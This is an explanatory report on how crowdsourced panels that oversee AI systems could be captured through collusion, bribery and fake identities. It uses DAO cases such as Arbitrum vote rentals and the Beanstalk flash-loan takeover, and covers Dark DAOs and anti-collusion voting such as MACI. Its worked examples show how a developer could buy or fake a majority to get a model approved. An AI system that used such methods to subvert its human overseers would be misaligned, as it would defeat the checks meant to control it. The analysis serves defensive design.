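# Robustness of crowdsourced AI oversight against collusion, bribery and fake identities

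## How crowds oversee AI systems and how a crowd can be captured

Crowdsourced AI oversight lets many people, rather than one office or company, judge AI systems. Some of it is already routine. Visitors to the website Arena compare answers from different models, and their votes produce a public ranking. Paid raters score the answers that developers use in training. Members of the public advise companies on the rules a model should follow, and on the social network X volunteers rate fact-check notes, some of which AI now writes. Here, an oversight body means any group of people whose votes, ratings or verdicts decide what happens to an AI system or how others judge it.

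Most of these crowds only influence a company's decision, but some proposals would let the crowd decide. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a global registry of AI agents (programs that pursue goals with little supervision). Developers, regulators, auditors, ethicists and ordinary users would vote on whether to approve high-risk agents, and jurors recruited from the public with economic incentives would settle disputes. Software would carry out the rulings, for instance by fining the losing side or cutting an agent's access to data. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which a panel of three people has 72 hours to resolve a dispute over an order flagged by an AI compliance agent. Later panels could cite the ruling as precedent.

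Someone who wants a particular verdict from a crowd overseeing an AI system can either argue for it or capture the crowd. Capturing a crowd means gaining enough control over it to decide its verdicts.

### Three attacks on a panel of 1,001

If a panel of 1,001 people decides by majority whether a developer may release a model, it takes 501 votes to win. A large panel is useful because individual mistakes and grudges tend to cancel out, but only if members decide independently. Designers of peer-to-peer computer networks rely on the same condition, which *I'm Shocked, Shocked To Find Collusion Going On* (2018) calls "the assumption of uncoordinated choice".

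Collusion breaks that condition. Members who are meant to judge independently coordinate their votes for a common gain, and they can swing the result with far fewer than 501 people. Suppose 50 members agree to vote for release while the other 951 vote as if by coin toss. Release then wins about 95% of the time. With 100 colluders, it loses less than 0.1% of the time. Colluders need more people when the rest of the panel leans against them. If 60% of the remaining members oppose release, the group needs about 168 people before the expected result favors release.

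Theory gives reason to expect blocs like this wherever a majority controls something valuable. *Proof of Stake*, a collection of essays by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, illustrates this with three players who divide a pot by majority vote. A and B can cut out C and take half each. C can then offer A two-thirds to switch sides, after which B, left with nothing, can offer C two-thirds. Whatever the division, some majority can do better by overturning it. Proofs that a voting scheme is stable usually assume that each player decides alone, so they may not hold once players form coalitions.

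Bribery means paying real members to vote in a given way. The members need not know each other or agree on anything. *Votes as buy orders*, Buterin's post on a research forum, gives an example that fits the panel almost exactly. An attacker stands to gain 20,000 points from a decision that would hurt each of 1,000 voters by 100 points. Each voter has a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote, so a voter who votes the attacker's way loses 1 point on average. The attacker offers each voter 5 points. Voters who consider only their own interest accept, because accepting leaves them 4 points better off on average than refusing. If all 1,000 accept, the attacker spends 5,000 points to gain 20,000, and the voters lose 100,000 between them from the decision.

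In general a self-interested voter accepts a bribe *B* when

$$B > D \times p$$

where *D* is the harm the voter would suffer from the bad decision and *p* is the chance that this one vote settles it. Much depends on *p*. On an evenly divided panel of 1,001, each member has about a 2.5% chance of being decisive. If the others lean 60 to 40, the chance drops to roughly one in thirty billion. So the price of a vote can collapse: once members expect the attacker to win anyway, their own votes cost them nothing to sell.

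Buterin concedes that votes tied to cryptocurrency holdings have seen far less open bribery than the arithmetic predicts. He attributes this to community spirit, the concentration of votes among large holders who know each other, and the immaturity of markets for trading votes. He doesn't expect any of these to last. A panel of 1,001 strangers would have, at most, community spirit to protect it from bribery.

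In a Sybil attack, one party takes part under many false identities. Suppose the organizers fill a 1,000-seat panel by lottery from 10,000 real volunteers. An attacker who adds about 1,100 fake accounts can expect around 100 seats, which is nearly always enough to decide a vote when the real members are evenly divided. Adding 10,000 fakes would win about half the seats. Because the attacker controls the fake members, it doesn't have to bribe them or risk their changing their minds.

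### What capture costs

A commenter on *Votes as buy orders* says that for a vote to be secure, the cost of corrupting it has to exceed the profit from doing so. An oversight body is therefore safe against a paying attacker only while the cost of capture, the least the attacker must spend to get the verdict it wants, exceeds what that verdict is worth to the attacker.

A defense deters an attacker if it makes the attack cost more than the attacker would gain, however much the attack would harm everyone else. In the bribery example, the decision did 100,000 points of damage, but a defense costing the attacker 20,001 points would have stopped it. If later panels follow precedent, as in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, one captured ruling could also benefit the attacker in many later cases.

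The cost side has four parts:

$$C = n_a c_a + n_v c_v + n_b c_b + qF$$

The attacker creates *n_a* fake accounts, buys or borrows *n_v* votes where votes are for sale, and bribes *n_b* members. Each of these three methods has its own unit cost *c*. The last term is the expected loss from punishment, which is the probability *q* of getting caught times the loss *F* that would follow. An attacker will look for the cheapest mix that yields a majority.

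In a hypothetical case where panel members would take $100 each, bribing 501 of them would cost $50,100, which is trivial next to the revenue from a major AI model. If the attacker also has a 5% chance of getting caught and losing $10 million, the expected cost rises by $500,000. Nearly all of the protection then comes from the law rather than the size of the crowd. An anonymous attacker, or one in a country that won't prosecute, doesn't face that added cost.

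Ordinary elections make bribes expensive in other ways too. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* lists three reasons why markets in votes usually fail: buying votes is generally a crime, a secret ballot lets a voter take the bribe and then vote as she pleases, and the seller has no assurance that the buyer will pay. The secret ballot stops being an obstacle when voters have a receipt, meaning anything that lets them prove to a briber how they voted. Without receipts, a briber whose recruits keep their word half the time pays double for each vote delivered.

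Fake accounts and bribes are also substitutes for each other. The personal essay *The Bribery Problem* points out that an attacker will keep creating accounts until the next one costs more than renting a real person's. Stricter identity checks therefore raise the cost of capture only up to the going rate for bribes. They can even make the crowd worse, since someone who expects to be paid for an account will put up with more hassle to get one than an honest volunteer will. The essay's example is Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, where the essayist tried to sign up a parent and gave up.

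### Why one party can pose as many

In 2002, John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed why neither testing newcomers nor having existing members vouch for them is enough on its own to keep out fake accounts. Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, was thinking about networks of computers that store each other's files. In his model, a participant sees only the messages it receives and has to work out whether two names belong to different parties. It can ask a trusted authority, run a test itself, or rely on names it has already accepted. Douceur proves four short results about the last two options when there is no trusted authority.

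The only direct way for two parties to prove that they are distinct is to do something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles in a limited time. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with *ρ* times that participant's resources can pass as *ρ* participants. If the panel admitted anyone whose cheap laptop could solve a puzzle, an attacker with the computing power of 501 cheap laptops would hold a majority. Everyone must also take the test at the same moment. Otherwise, an attacker can pass under one name, then reuse the machine to pass under another, without limit.

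The other two concern vouching. If *q* existing members are enough to admit a newcomer, then *q* dishonest members can admit as many fake identities as they like. Even without accomplices, an attacker can exploit members testing newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 1,001 honest members, and any seven of them can admit a newcomer by vouching. One attacker with ordinary resources can present a different identity to each group of seven and get 143 identities accepted.

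To avoid all this, participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone else at the same time, and each newcomer would need more members vouching for them than there are bad members in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale. His proofs are about machines, and tests of human attention are harder to pass in bulk than computational puzzles. The logic still applies to people because an attacker with money can pay them for their attention.

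*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no way for an authority to ensure that each person gets exactly one identity, so people who read his paper as an endorsement of central registration give it too much credit. In practice, somebody has to check identities by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and then keep track of lost and stolen credentials. The authority can also be easy to overlook. A website that accepts one account per phone number is in effect using phone companies as its registrar, and they may change their rules for reasons unrelated to the website.

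### What blockchains record

Much of the evidence on what these attacks cost comes from cryptocurrency projects. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. The computers follow shared rules to agree on each new batch of entries, so no bank or registrar has to maintain the record, and anyone can read a public blockchain. A token is a unit on that record that people can hold and trade. Some tokens serve as money, and others let their holders use a service or vote. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written when someone triggers it. It can hold tokens and pay them out when a condition is met, without a middleman.

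A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a body run by votes recorded on a blockchain, often with a treasury to spend. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) explain in *Slaying the Dragon* that each token usually carries one vote, a rule called token-weighted voting. A holder with enough tokens to sway a result alone is called a whale.

Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) are useful for studying capture because they do much of their business in public and hold enough money to tempt real attackers. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 DAOs with large treasuries. In all but one, everyone can see each vote as soon as it comes in. The paper also reviews 28 known attacks from an earlier survey. In ten, attackers tried to acquire enough tokens to win a vote. Five of those attempts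 failed, and in each of the five a trusted party had the power to veto the proposal or refuse to certify the result.

Compound, a lending service governed by a DAO, had nobody with a veto in July 2024. Over four months, attackers had built up more than 680,000 voting tokens across 29 addresses, borrowing some of them through Compound itself. Members of its forum suspected about half that number. The attackers' first two proposals failed. On the third, opponents cast fewer votes than before, probably because they expected it to fail too. Then 82% of the votes in favor arrived in a burst that began 34 minutes before voting closed, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. Compound's voters afterwards appointed someone with a veto. Pahari and colleagues count seven other DAOs where votes are for sale, nothing protects against a late surge, and nobody can intervene.

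This evidence applies only partly to AI oversight. An attacker who captures a DAO can often take its treasury directly, whereas someone who manipulates a verdict on an AI model benefits indirectly, so the number of attacks on DAOs is a poor guide to how often anyone would attack a panel on AI. The mechanics of the attacks carry over better, because inattentive voters and last-minute surges don't depend on tokens. The public record is also incomplete, since it shows payments on the blockchain but not deals made elsewhere.

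### Votes by money or by person

A body that anyone can join must decide whether to allocate votes by money or by person. Buterin describes problems with both in essays on collusion (2019) and coin voting (2021). People can buy votes that are allocated by money, while allocating votes by person requires someone to verify that each voter is a real, separate person.

Weighting votes by tokens solves the Sybil problem, because a holder who splits 1,000 tokens among 100 accounts still has 1,000 votes. But a voting token combines a financial stake in the project with a say in its decisions, and the two are easy to separate. A borrower can vote with tokens and then return them, leaving the lender with the loss if the decision ruins their value. Cryptocurrency exchanges can also vote with tokens that customers leave on deposit, and a generous interest rate is then, in effect, a bribe. Rules that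 lock up tokens during a vote slow this down, but people can get around them by trading claims on the locked tokens. Even without an attacker, token-based voting tends to give control to the rich. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a comparison in which voting power was more concentrated under token-based voting than under voting by shares or reputation. It adds that no current DAO caps the voting power of AI agents.

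Voting by person is vulnerable to Douceur's problem because online accounts are cheap in bulk. Buterin doubts that official documents would remain reliable once there was enough to gain from forging them. He argues that criminals already forge them and that hostile governments could print passports by the million. The institutions that issue documents can also refuse them to people they want to exclude. Even a perfect register of humans would not prevent bribery, since an attacker who pays 10,000 real people a cent each to press a button gets the same result as one who runs 10,000 fake accounts. Buterin therefore also wants identities that their owners cannot credibly rent out or sell.

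The dilemma is less severe for a body that isn't open to everyone. If a government drew the 1,001 panelists from its electoral roll, an attacker couldn't get a seat with tokens or fake sign-ups. The public would then have to trust whoever keeps the roll and runs the draw, which is the kind of central control that Chaffer and colleagues hope to avoid. They suggest giving more weight to subject experts and to participants with a good record, but somebody has to decide who is an expert and what makes a record good. Buterin sees the same difficulty in any scheme that rewards participation, because measuring participation already takes a robust system of governance. He tentatively suggests starting with ten to a hundred hand-picked contributors and letting each round of members set the criteria for the next.

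## Renting votes in the Arbitrum DAO

Arbitrum is a network that handles transactions for the blockchain Ethereum. Holders of its token, ARB, govern it through a DAO in which each token carries one vote. Most holders never vote. A holder can keep the tokens but lend their votes to a representative, called a delegate, and can take the votes back at any time.

Colebrander and Nave's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes LobbyFi, a business that rents out delegated votes. Holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi in return for income, and LobbyFi sells the use of the whole pool, one decision at a time. A buyer either pays a fixed price in ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) or bids in an auction, where the side that bids more in total gets the votes. If the bids fall short of a minimum, LobbyFi abstains with the entire pool. Its team chooses which decisions to list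 and can vote against a proposal it considers harmful instead of selling the votes. By spring 2025 the pool held about 19 million votes, most of them from a delegation of 18.9 million ARB.

### The election of April 2025

That spring the DAO elected three of twelve candidates to an Oversight and Transparency Committee. Voting ran from March 27 to April 3. The committee supervises OpCo, a company that runs operations for the DAO, and has authority over contracts with the people and firms working for it.

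A user called hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ETH, about $10,000, to cast 19.3 million votes for Joseph Schiarizzi, founder of the crypto project Open Dollar. Buying that many tokens would have cost about $6.5 million. According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, the post he was seeking could pay about 66 ETH over a year, including a possible bonus, or about 13 times the price of the votes. Schiarizzi said he had not asked for the votes and called vote buying "underpriced and risky".

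CryptoSlate reported that the vote had decided a new member of the committee. blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) dated the purchase to April 6 and told readers that it "helped secure a seat". But voting had closed three days before that date, and Schiarizzi lost. The DAO's own ballot page, Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo*, gives these totals for the top five:

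| Candidate | Votes (millions) | Won a seat |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick McCorry | 54.59 | Yes |
| A.J. Warner | 50.21 | Yes |
| Frisson | 40.74 | Yes |
| Joseph Schiarizzi | 26.31 | No |
| Pedro Breuer | 12.30 | No |

Schiarizzi finished 14.4 million votes short of third place, so the buyer would have needed a pool about 75% larger. Without the rented votes, Schiarizzi would have had about 7 million and come sixth. Both estimates assume that all the rented votes went to him, but the ballot was private, and he had only the buyer's claim that they did.

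The purchase affected how other people voted. While voting was still open, the delegate SEEDgov explained its choices in the forum thread Entropy's *OpCo*. It wrote that once someone had bought the pool, the election was no longer about picking the best-prepared candidates. It said delegates were concentrating their votes to get candidates they trusted past 20 million, so it limited itself to three names. If it was right about the others, the $10,000 purchase moved many votes that the buyer hadn't paid for, mostly against the buyer. Schiarizzi thought that disclosing the purchase himself had hurt his chances. A participant in the later thread *DAO Discussion* pointed out that the DAO had been lucky in the format, because the rented votes would have put Schiarizzi on the committee if there had been five seats to fill.

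### A stress test on the Security Council

Six months later LobbyFi sold votes in a more sensitive election. Any nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council can make an emergency change to the network's software without waiting for a DAO vote. Six seats come up for election every six months. One candidate in the autumn 2025 election was blockful, a company that studies the security of DAO governance. It bought votes from LobbyFi and announced within minutes that the purchase was a stress test. It said that if it won, it would resign unless the DAO voted to keep it.

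The post announcing the test, blockful's *Governance Security*, doesn't give the number of votes. A delegate who replied put the price at 1.4 ETH, and blockful did not dispute the figure. Blockful didn't win. Entropy, a firm that works for the DAO, said delegates had used votes they held in reserve to push blockful out of the top six.

One delegate still wanted blockful on the council because it understood this kind of attack. Another, who had worked on the council's smart contracts, objected that a winner who resigned would leave the council a signer short or force it to change its signers twice. Entropy accused blockful of having "manufactured its own necessity" by carrying out the attack it wanted to study. Blockful replied that it had already told the Arbitrum Foundation about the risk, that the Foundation had referred the company to the DAO for funding, and that the DAO had rejected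 its grant request.

In both elections, delegates improvised a defense when they saw the purchase and still had votes to use against it. They can't rely on this defense because nobody can change a vote in a Security Council election after casting it, and votes lose weight steadily after the first week. The declining weight discourages the kind of late surge that won the Compound vote, but it also weakens any votes that honest delegates hold in reserve.

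By blockful's estimate, a guaranteed seat takes about 30 million ARB, worth around $8.5 million at the time. The real threshold may be lower. BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026) reports that the top candidate in the following election received 25.19 million weighted votes. LobbyFi's 2025 pool, used at full weight, would have supplied about three quarters of that. However, one seat gives an attacker little, because it takes four of the twelve to block an emergency change.

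### Why votes are so much cheaper than tokens

At the April price, renting a vote cost about a twentieth of a cent, while buying the token behind it cost about 34 cents. The renter gets a say in one decision, which is all the holder gives up, while a buyer gets every future vote and can sell the token later.

A holder with 10,000 ARB, worth about $3,400, would receive about $5.20 of the April payment if LobbyFi passed on everything. If the margin in a vote is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of 100 million votes, her 10,000 votes would change the result once in 10,000 decisions. Even if the wrong result made her tokens worthless, her expected loss would be 34 cents, so she would gain by renting out her votes whatever the buyer wants.

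On the same assumption, the pool's combined 19.3 million votes would change the result about 19% of the time. If the wrong result wiped out the token, the owners as a group would be accepting an expected loss of about $1.25 million in exchange for $10,000. Each small holder can ignore that loss because her own decision to rent out her votes barely affects it.

A large owner has to consider how a vote could affect the token's price. If one holder owned the 18.9 million ARB in LobbyFi's pool, renting them out for $10,000 would make sense only if a bad result lowered the token's price by less than about 0.8%. A weak committee appointment might well lower the price by less than that, but a raid on the treasury would not. Delegates are attractive targets for bribes because they can control many votes without owning the tokens. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, points out that a successful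 attack therefore costs them little or nothing.

LobbyFi's pricing doesn't raise the cost of capture to the value of the verdict. Its team told Colebrander and Nave that when a proposal has an identifiable beneficiary, the price is generally 1% of the expected gain. In other cases the team aims to undercut the cost of borrowing tokens. The 5 ETH that hitmonlee.eth paid was closer to 8% of what the committee post could pay, but LobbyFi has also sold 20.1 million votes for less than $150. Any price set as a small share of the buyer's gain leaves the buyer with a profit if the pool decides the result.

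Estimates based on the price of tokens can therefore be badly misleading. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) calculated that overturning most votes on four DAO platforms by buying tokens would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In Nethermind's *Part 2*, a study of Arbitrum that the DAO commissioned, the attacker combines cheaper methods. It needs about 200 million votes to pass an ordinary proposal, and gets them as follows:

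- It borrows 50 million ARB at a small rate of interest.
- It rents 20 million votes from LobbyFi.
- It buys 100 million ARB and hedges them with contracts that pay out if the price falls.
- It buys the last 30 million without a hedge, and could lose about 3.9 million ARB on them in an average week of falling prices.

Nethermind estimated the total cost, including trading costs, at about 18 million ARB ($7 million), or 9% of the tokens' value. An attack would therefore be profitable if a proposal paid out more than 20 million ARB. The attacker would still need far more than $7 million upfront to buy tokens and put up collateral for the loans.

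A single vote on an AI oversight panel without tokens can be cheap to buy for the same reason. But unless the designers allow delegation, panelists can't hand their votes to a website that pools them, so a briber has to find and pay each panelist separately.

### Borrowed votes and the Beanstalk takeover

Renting votes requires willing holders, but in April 2022 an attacker took over Beanstalk without needing any. Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a steady value of one dollar, and depositors governed it by vote. Halborn's *Explained* describes an emergency procedure in Beanstalk's rules that let a two-thirds majority skip the usual process and put a proposal into effect after 24 hours.

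The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds, waited out the 24 hours and then took a flash loan. A borrower must take out and repay a flash loan within a single blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender risks almost nothing and asks for no collateral. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* reports that the loan included about $350 million in the stablecoin Dai. The attacker deposited the borrowed money to get more than 79% of the votes, used the emergency procedure to approve the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million.

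Nobody could respond, because voting and execution happened in the same transaction. Omniscia, which had audited Beanstalk, blamed a governance flaw that left the protocol open to flash loans, and said the code in use differed from the code it had checked. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk's developers disputed that account.

The standard defense is to put time between getting votes, casting them and carrying out the result. Castle Labs' *Exploring the Viability of Governance Attacks* sets out Arbitrum's timetable. The system records how many votes each account has three days after someone formally submits a proposal. Voting then lasts 14 days, plus two more if the proposal reaches the required level of support in the last two. Changes to the network's software take effect at least 18 days after that. A flash loan doesn't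 work under this timetable because the borrower has to repay it long before the system records balances.

Recording balances in advance does less against ordinary loans. Someone can borrow tokens for a few days around the record date, return them, and still vote, with no stake in the result by then. Nethermind suggests that on important proposals the DAO should count only votes delegated at least a month earlier. Borrowers would then pay more interest, and buyers would bear the risk of a falling price for longer. Neither rule would stop LobbyFi, because holders have already delegated their votes to it when the system records balances, and it sells only the decision on how to use them.

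The last defense is an emergency veto, as it was in the five failed DAO attacks that Pahari and colleagues reviewed. Sources disagree about whether Arbitrum has one. blockful lists vetoing proposals among the Security Council's powers, but Castle Labs found no formal veto and recommended creating one for governance changes and for treasury transfers above $5 million. The council is elected by the same token holders whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. blockful also noted that the exchange Binance held more than 800 million ARB, enough to vote council members out. In 2020, several exchanges, including Binance, used customers' tokens to help the new owner of the company Steemit replace the people running its blockchain.

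AI oversight could easily copy the delay between a vote and its effect. A panel's approval of a model could take effect two weeks after the vote, which would give outsiders time to look for signs that the result was bought. The same delay would be a poor rule for a panel deciding whether to shut down a dangerous system, because the system could cause harm in the meantime.

### Whether to allow a vote market

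Most tokens are not used to vote. Supporters of vote markets argue that a market pays owners for the use of these votes and lets people without large holdings gain influence. LobbyFi described the existing system to CryptoSlate as a "7-party plutocracy". Supporters also argue that private deals over votes happen anyway, and that a public market at least shows who is buying and at what price. The two Arbitrum elections support this last point, since delegates could not have reacted without knowing about the purchases.

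The claim about idle holders is weaker. Renting out votes gives a holder no new reason to read proposals, so turnout rises without any increase in attention. Even an unsold pool can help a proposal take effect, because LobbyFi's abstentions count toward the quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid vote. Critics add that a renter can push through a harmful decision without owning anything that would lose value. JoJo, a delegate, opposed a ban but worried in *DAO Discussion* that if the number of rented votes ever matched or exceeded the winning margin, people would always wonder whether the DAO had chosen the best person.

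Few delegates in that thread wanted a ban. As long as people can trade and delegate tokens, they can sell the votes that come with them, and a ban would push the sales into hidden deals that nobody could respond to. One delegate thought that taking away holders' right to sell their votes would discredit the DAO more than LobbyFi had.

Another proposal was to cap how many votes one voter could give a single candidate. With a cap of 10 million, LobbyFi would have had to spread the rest of its votes among other candidates, and Schiarizzi would have received about 17 million votes. But a holder of 20 million tokens could get around the cap by splitting them between two accounts, so the cap would remove the protection that token-weighted voting offers against fake identities.

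Staking would compete with LobbyFi by paying holders to lock up their tokens and delegate the votes to someone active in the DAO. Renting out votes once a month at the April price would earn holders just under 2% a year, so a reward of 2% might be enough. Paying it on the roughly 320 million ARB already delegated would cost the DAO 6.4 million ARB a year. A subsidized rival could still outbid the DAO. Colebrander and Nave describe one such platform, Event Horizon, which offered about 15% on delegated tokens, funded by another network's incentives. The holders of 200 passes decide how to use its whole pool of votes, with help from AI agents that can also vote on their own. When few pass holders take part, each participant controls more of the pool.

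Rented votes would matter less if delegates had more voting power. Nethermind estimates that another 30 million votes from honest delegates would nearly double the cost of an attack, from 18 to 34 million ARB. But delegated votes fell 12% in a year. Strengthening delegates would also give more power to a small group, since the top five already cast about 40% of all votes.

AGV, the DAO's gaming investment arm, proposed a narrower rule for its 2026 council elections. If a candidate won only because of votes bought on a platform, the DAO would hold a second vote on whether to confirm the result. An attacker would then have to win again under public scrutiny. The rule depends on knowing which votes were bought, so it works only for open purchases.

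### Measuring decentralization by voting blocs

One buyer can rent the votes of thousands of separate token holders through a pool and decide how they are all cast. People usually judge whether a DAO is decentralized by how evenly its tokens are held, so a DAO whose votes are rented this way can still look decentralized.

Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, propose counting groups instead. They first put voters whose interests line up across a set of decisions into the same bloc. Then they measure how evenly the tokens are spread among the blocs. Their main version depends only on the largest one:

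$$\text{voting-bloc entropy} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{tokens in the largest bloc}}{\text{all tokens}}\right)$$

If 20 independent holders each have 5% of the tokens, the score is about 4.3. If eight of them then rent their votes to the same buyer, the largest bloc has 40% and the score drops to 1.3, even though nobody's holdings have changed. A score below 1 means that one bloc has a majority.

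The measure handles several cases that token counts get wrong. A whale who spreads tokens over many accounts doesn't change the score, because all the accounts share the same interests. The measure groups voters who don't care about the results into a single bloc, which reflects how apathy leaves the remaining voters with more power. In one of the paper's examples, half the tokens go unused and voters other than the whales favor yes by two to one. Whales with 12.6% of all tokens can then force a no.

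Fábrega and colleagues also prove that the risk of widespread bribery rises as a DAO becomes more decentralized, because each vote has less influence and so sells for less. Bribery then reverses the decentralization by gathering the votes into one bloc. Adding members to an AI oversight panel would run into the same problem, because an attacker would have to buy more votes but could pay less for each.

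Nobody can observe voters' interests directly, so the researchers estimate them from public data such as past votes. This works best for blocs that have already acted together. A group that voted independently for years and then sold its votes for one decision would still look independent until that decision was over. The estimate can also mistake agreement for collusion. Several Arbitrum delegates backed the same three committee candidates and gave detailed reasons for doing so, but their votes alone would look the same if they had colluded.

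## Secret vote buying and secret ballots

Delegates in the two Arbitrum elections could respond to the rented votes because LobbyFi sells them openly. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) report in *B-Privacy* that LobbyFi controls 8–14% of the votes on major Arbitrum proposals. They put the vote market around Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, at more than $250 million.

In *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018), Daian, Kell, Miers and Juels described how software could buy votes in secret. They used the term "Dark DAO" for a vote-buying cartel whose members, size and payments stay hidden.

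### How a Dark DAO buys votes

The simplest way to automate vote buying is a smart contract that holds a voter's tokens until voting ends, votes as the buyer wants, and then returns the tokens with a payment. Neither side has to trust the other, but anyone can count the votes the contract bought.

A Dark DAO runs the deal inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor where even the machine's owner can't see or alter a running program. The hardware can also prove remotely which program it is running. On a blockchain, a voter acts through a private key, a secret number used to sign her votes and payments. The Dark DAO's program keeps this key inside the hardware. She can still use it to spend her money, but only the buyer can direct the vote she has sold. Both sides can check the program before they agree, so they know that it will deliver both the vote and the payment. They only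 have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

The program can hide its members even from the buyer. It can also act only if it gains control of enough votes to win. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. Even a small Dark DAO could discredit an honest result, since outsiders wouldn't know how small it was. Daian and colleagues concluded that online votes should serve as signals rather than decisions. Most crowds that judge AI systems already provide only signals, but a company that relies on a bought signal will still be misled.

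Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built a working prototype for secret vote buying. Sellers had to look like any other voters on the blockchain, the buyer had to pay if and only if it got the vote, and sellers had to give up nothing beyond the vote they agreed to sell. Joining and collecting a first bribe cost a seller about a third of a cent in fees. An investigator could pose as a buyer to identify sellers, but would have to pay for their votes, which would subsidize the market.

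Reliable enforcement also makes a cheaper kind of bribe practical. Suppose again that a bad decision would cost each of 1,000 voters 100 points. The buyer offers each voter 0.01 points to vote its way, plus another 100 if their vote is decisive. Each voter is slightly better off accepting, whatever the others do. If they all accept, the vote is unanimous, no single vote is decisive, and the buyer pays 10 points in total. The practical obstacle is coordinating so many voters, and a Dark DAO automates that coordination.

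Austgen and colleagues did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat in 2023 because a few large token holders decided most DAO votes, and a briber could approach them directly. The risk is greater for a large body whose members have equal votes and cast them online with keys they generated themselves, as the members of a global AI panel might. A panel that votes on paper in a supervised room doesn't have this problem. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) also built a wallet platform around the technique behind Dark DAOs to show that one person or organization doesn't necessarily control each private key.

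### Ballots that a voter can't prove

Election designers have three defenses against vote buying, each stronger than the last. The weakest, ballot secrecy, hides individual votes from observers but may still let a voter prove her choice to a buyer. Some early electronic voting systems, for example, gave voters a cryptographic receipt to check that their votes had counted. Benaloh and Tuinstra pointed out in 1994 that the same receipt would help voters sell their votes. The second defense, receipt-freeness, prevents a voter from proving afterwards how she voted, even if she wants to.

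Coercion resistance also protects against a buyer who deals with the voter before she votes, for instance by demanding her key. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to provide it. An authority can send each voter a key over a channel that nobody can tap, so she can give the buyer a convincing fake. Or the system can let her vote again after the buyer has gone.

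DAOs have been slow to adopt any of this. Snapshot, a widely used voting platform, can encrypt votes, but only until voting ends, so a buyer can wait until then to check a vote before paying for it.

Buterin's post *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (2019), which gave the system MACI its name, adapts revoting to blockchains. Voters post encrypted messages that only a coordinator can read. Each message either casts a vote or replaces the voter's key. The coordinator processes the messages in order and ignores any signed with a key the voter had already replaced.

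Suppose Alice has agreed to sell her vote to a developer who wants a panel to approve a model:

1. In the morning, she secretly replaces her key.
2. At noon, she votes to approve the model, signs with the old key and shows the buyer this message.
3. In the afternoon, she votes against approval and signs with the new key.

The buyer can confirm that the noon message is on the blockchain and contains a vote for approval, but can't tell whether it counted. Even if Alice had kept her word, she couldn't prove that the vote counted, so the buyer can't tell honest sellers from cheats.

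A commenter on the post noticed that the first person to send a message in a round could prove that she had not replaced her key beforehand. Buterin answered that voting software could replace everyone's key automatically as soon as the round opened.

After the vote, the coordinator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it handled the messages correctly without revealing them. According to the MACI specification by WhiteHat, Tan and colleagues, a dishonest coordinator cannot censor votes or tamper with the count. It can still read every vote and tell a vote buyer which bribed voters did not vote as agreed. If an AI company acted as coordinator for a panel judging its own model, it would know who had voted against the model.

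Gangemi and Manzano Kharman (2023), in *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum*, want to use MACI for judges who settle online disputes, but call MACI's reliance on a central authority its "one major flaw". Several parties could share the coordinator's job, so that a vote buyer would have to corrupt more than one of them, but the version of MACI they describe didn't offer this.

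MACI also depends on someone checking that each registered key belongs to a different eligible person, because it does nothing against fake identities.

### Proving control of a key

Alice could sell her key instead of her vote. Buterin's design discourages this by requiring a deposit that anyone with the key can take. The buyer could steal the deposit, and Alice could try to replace the key before the buyer used it.

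Trusted hardware removes both risks. The buyer never sees the key, so can't take the deposit, and the program stops Alice from replacing the key. Buterin listed this attack as unsolved. Kelkar and colleagues point out that it also defeats voting systems designed to resist coercion.

They propose that each voter prove she has unrestricted use of her key before voting. An ordinary proof that she knows the key isn't enough, because the hardware could produce one for her. She can complete their proof only by sending the key unencrypted through a channel she can read, so the buyer has to assume she has a copy and can vote as she likes. The proof shows that nobody can lock her out of using the key, though others may also have it.

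Kelkar and colleagues built two versions:

- **Trusted hardware:** An approved program shows the voter her key on request and certifies that it does so. This works only if nobody can practically run the program inside another piece of trusted hardware. It also depends on the hardware being secure, and researchers have found serious flaws in Intel's version, which the company later patched.
- **Bitcoin-mining chips:** The voter solves a puzzle within a time limit, using a chip that accepts only unencrypted data. Solving the puzzle almost certainly reveals the key to her.

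Few members of the public own a mining machine. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) needs far fewer calculations because each one has to wait for the one before. A group of computers that have split a key between them must communicate at every step, so the delays add up. The researchers say this could let honest voters use ordinary hardware.

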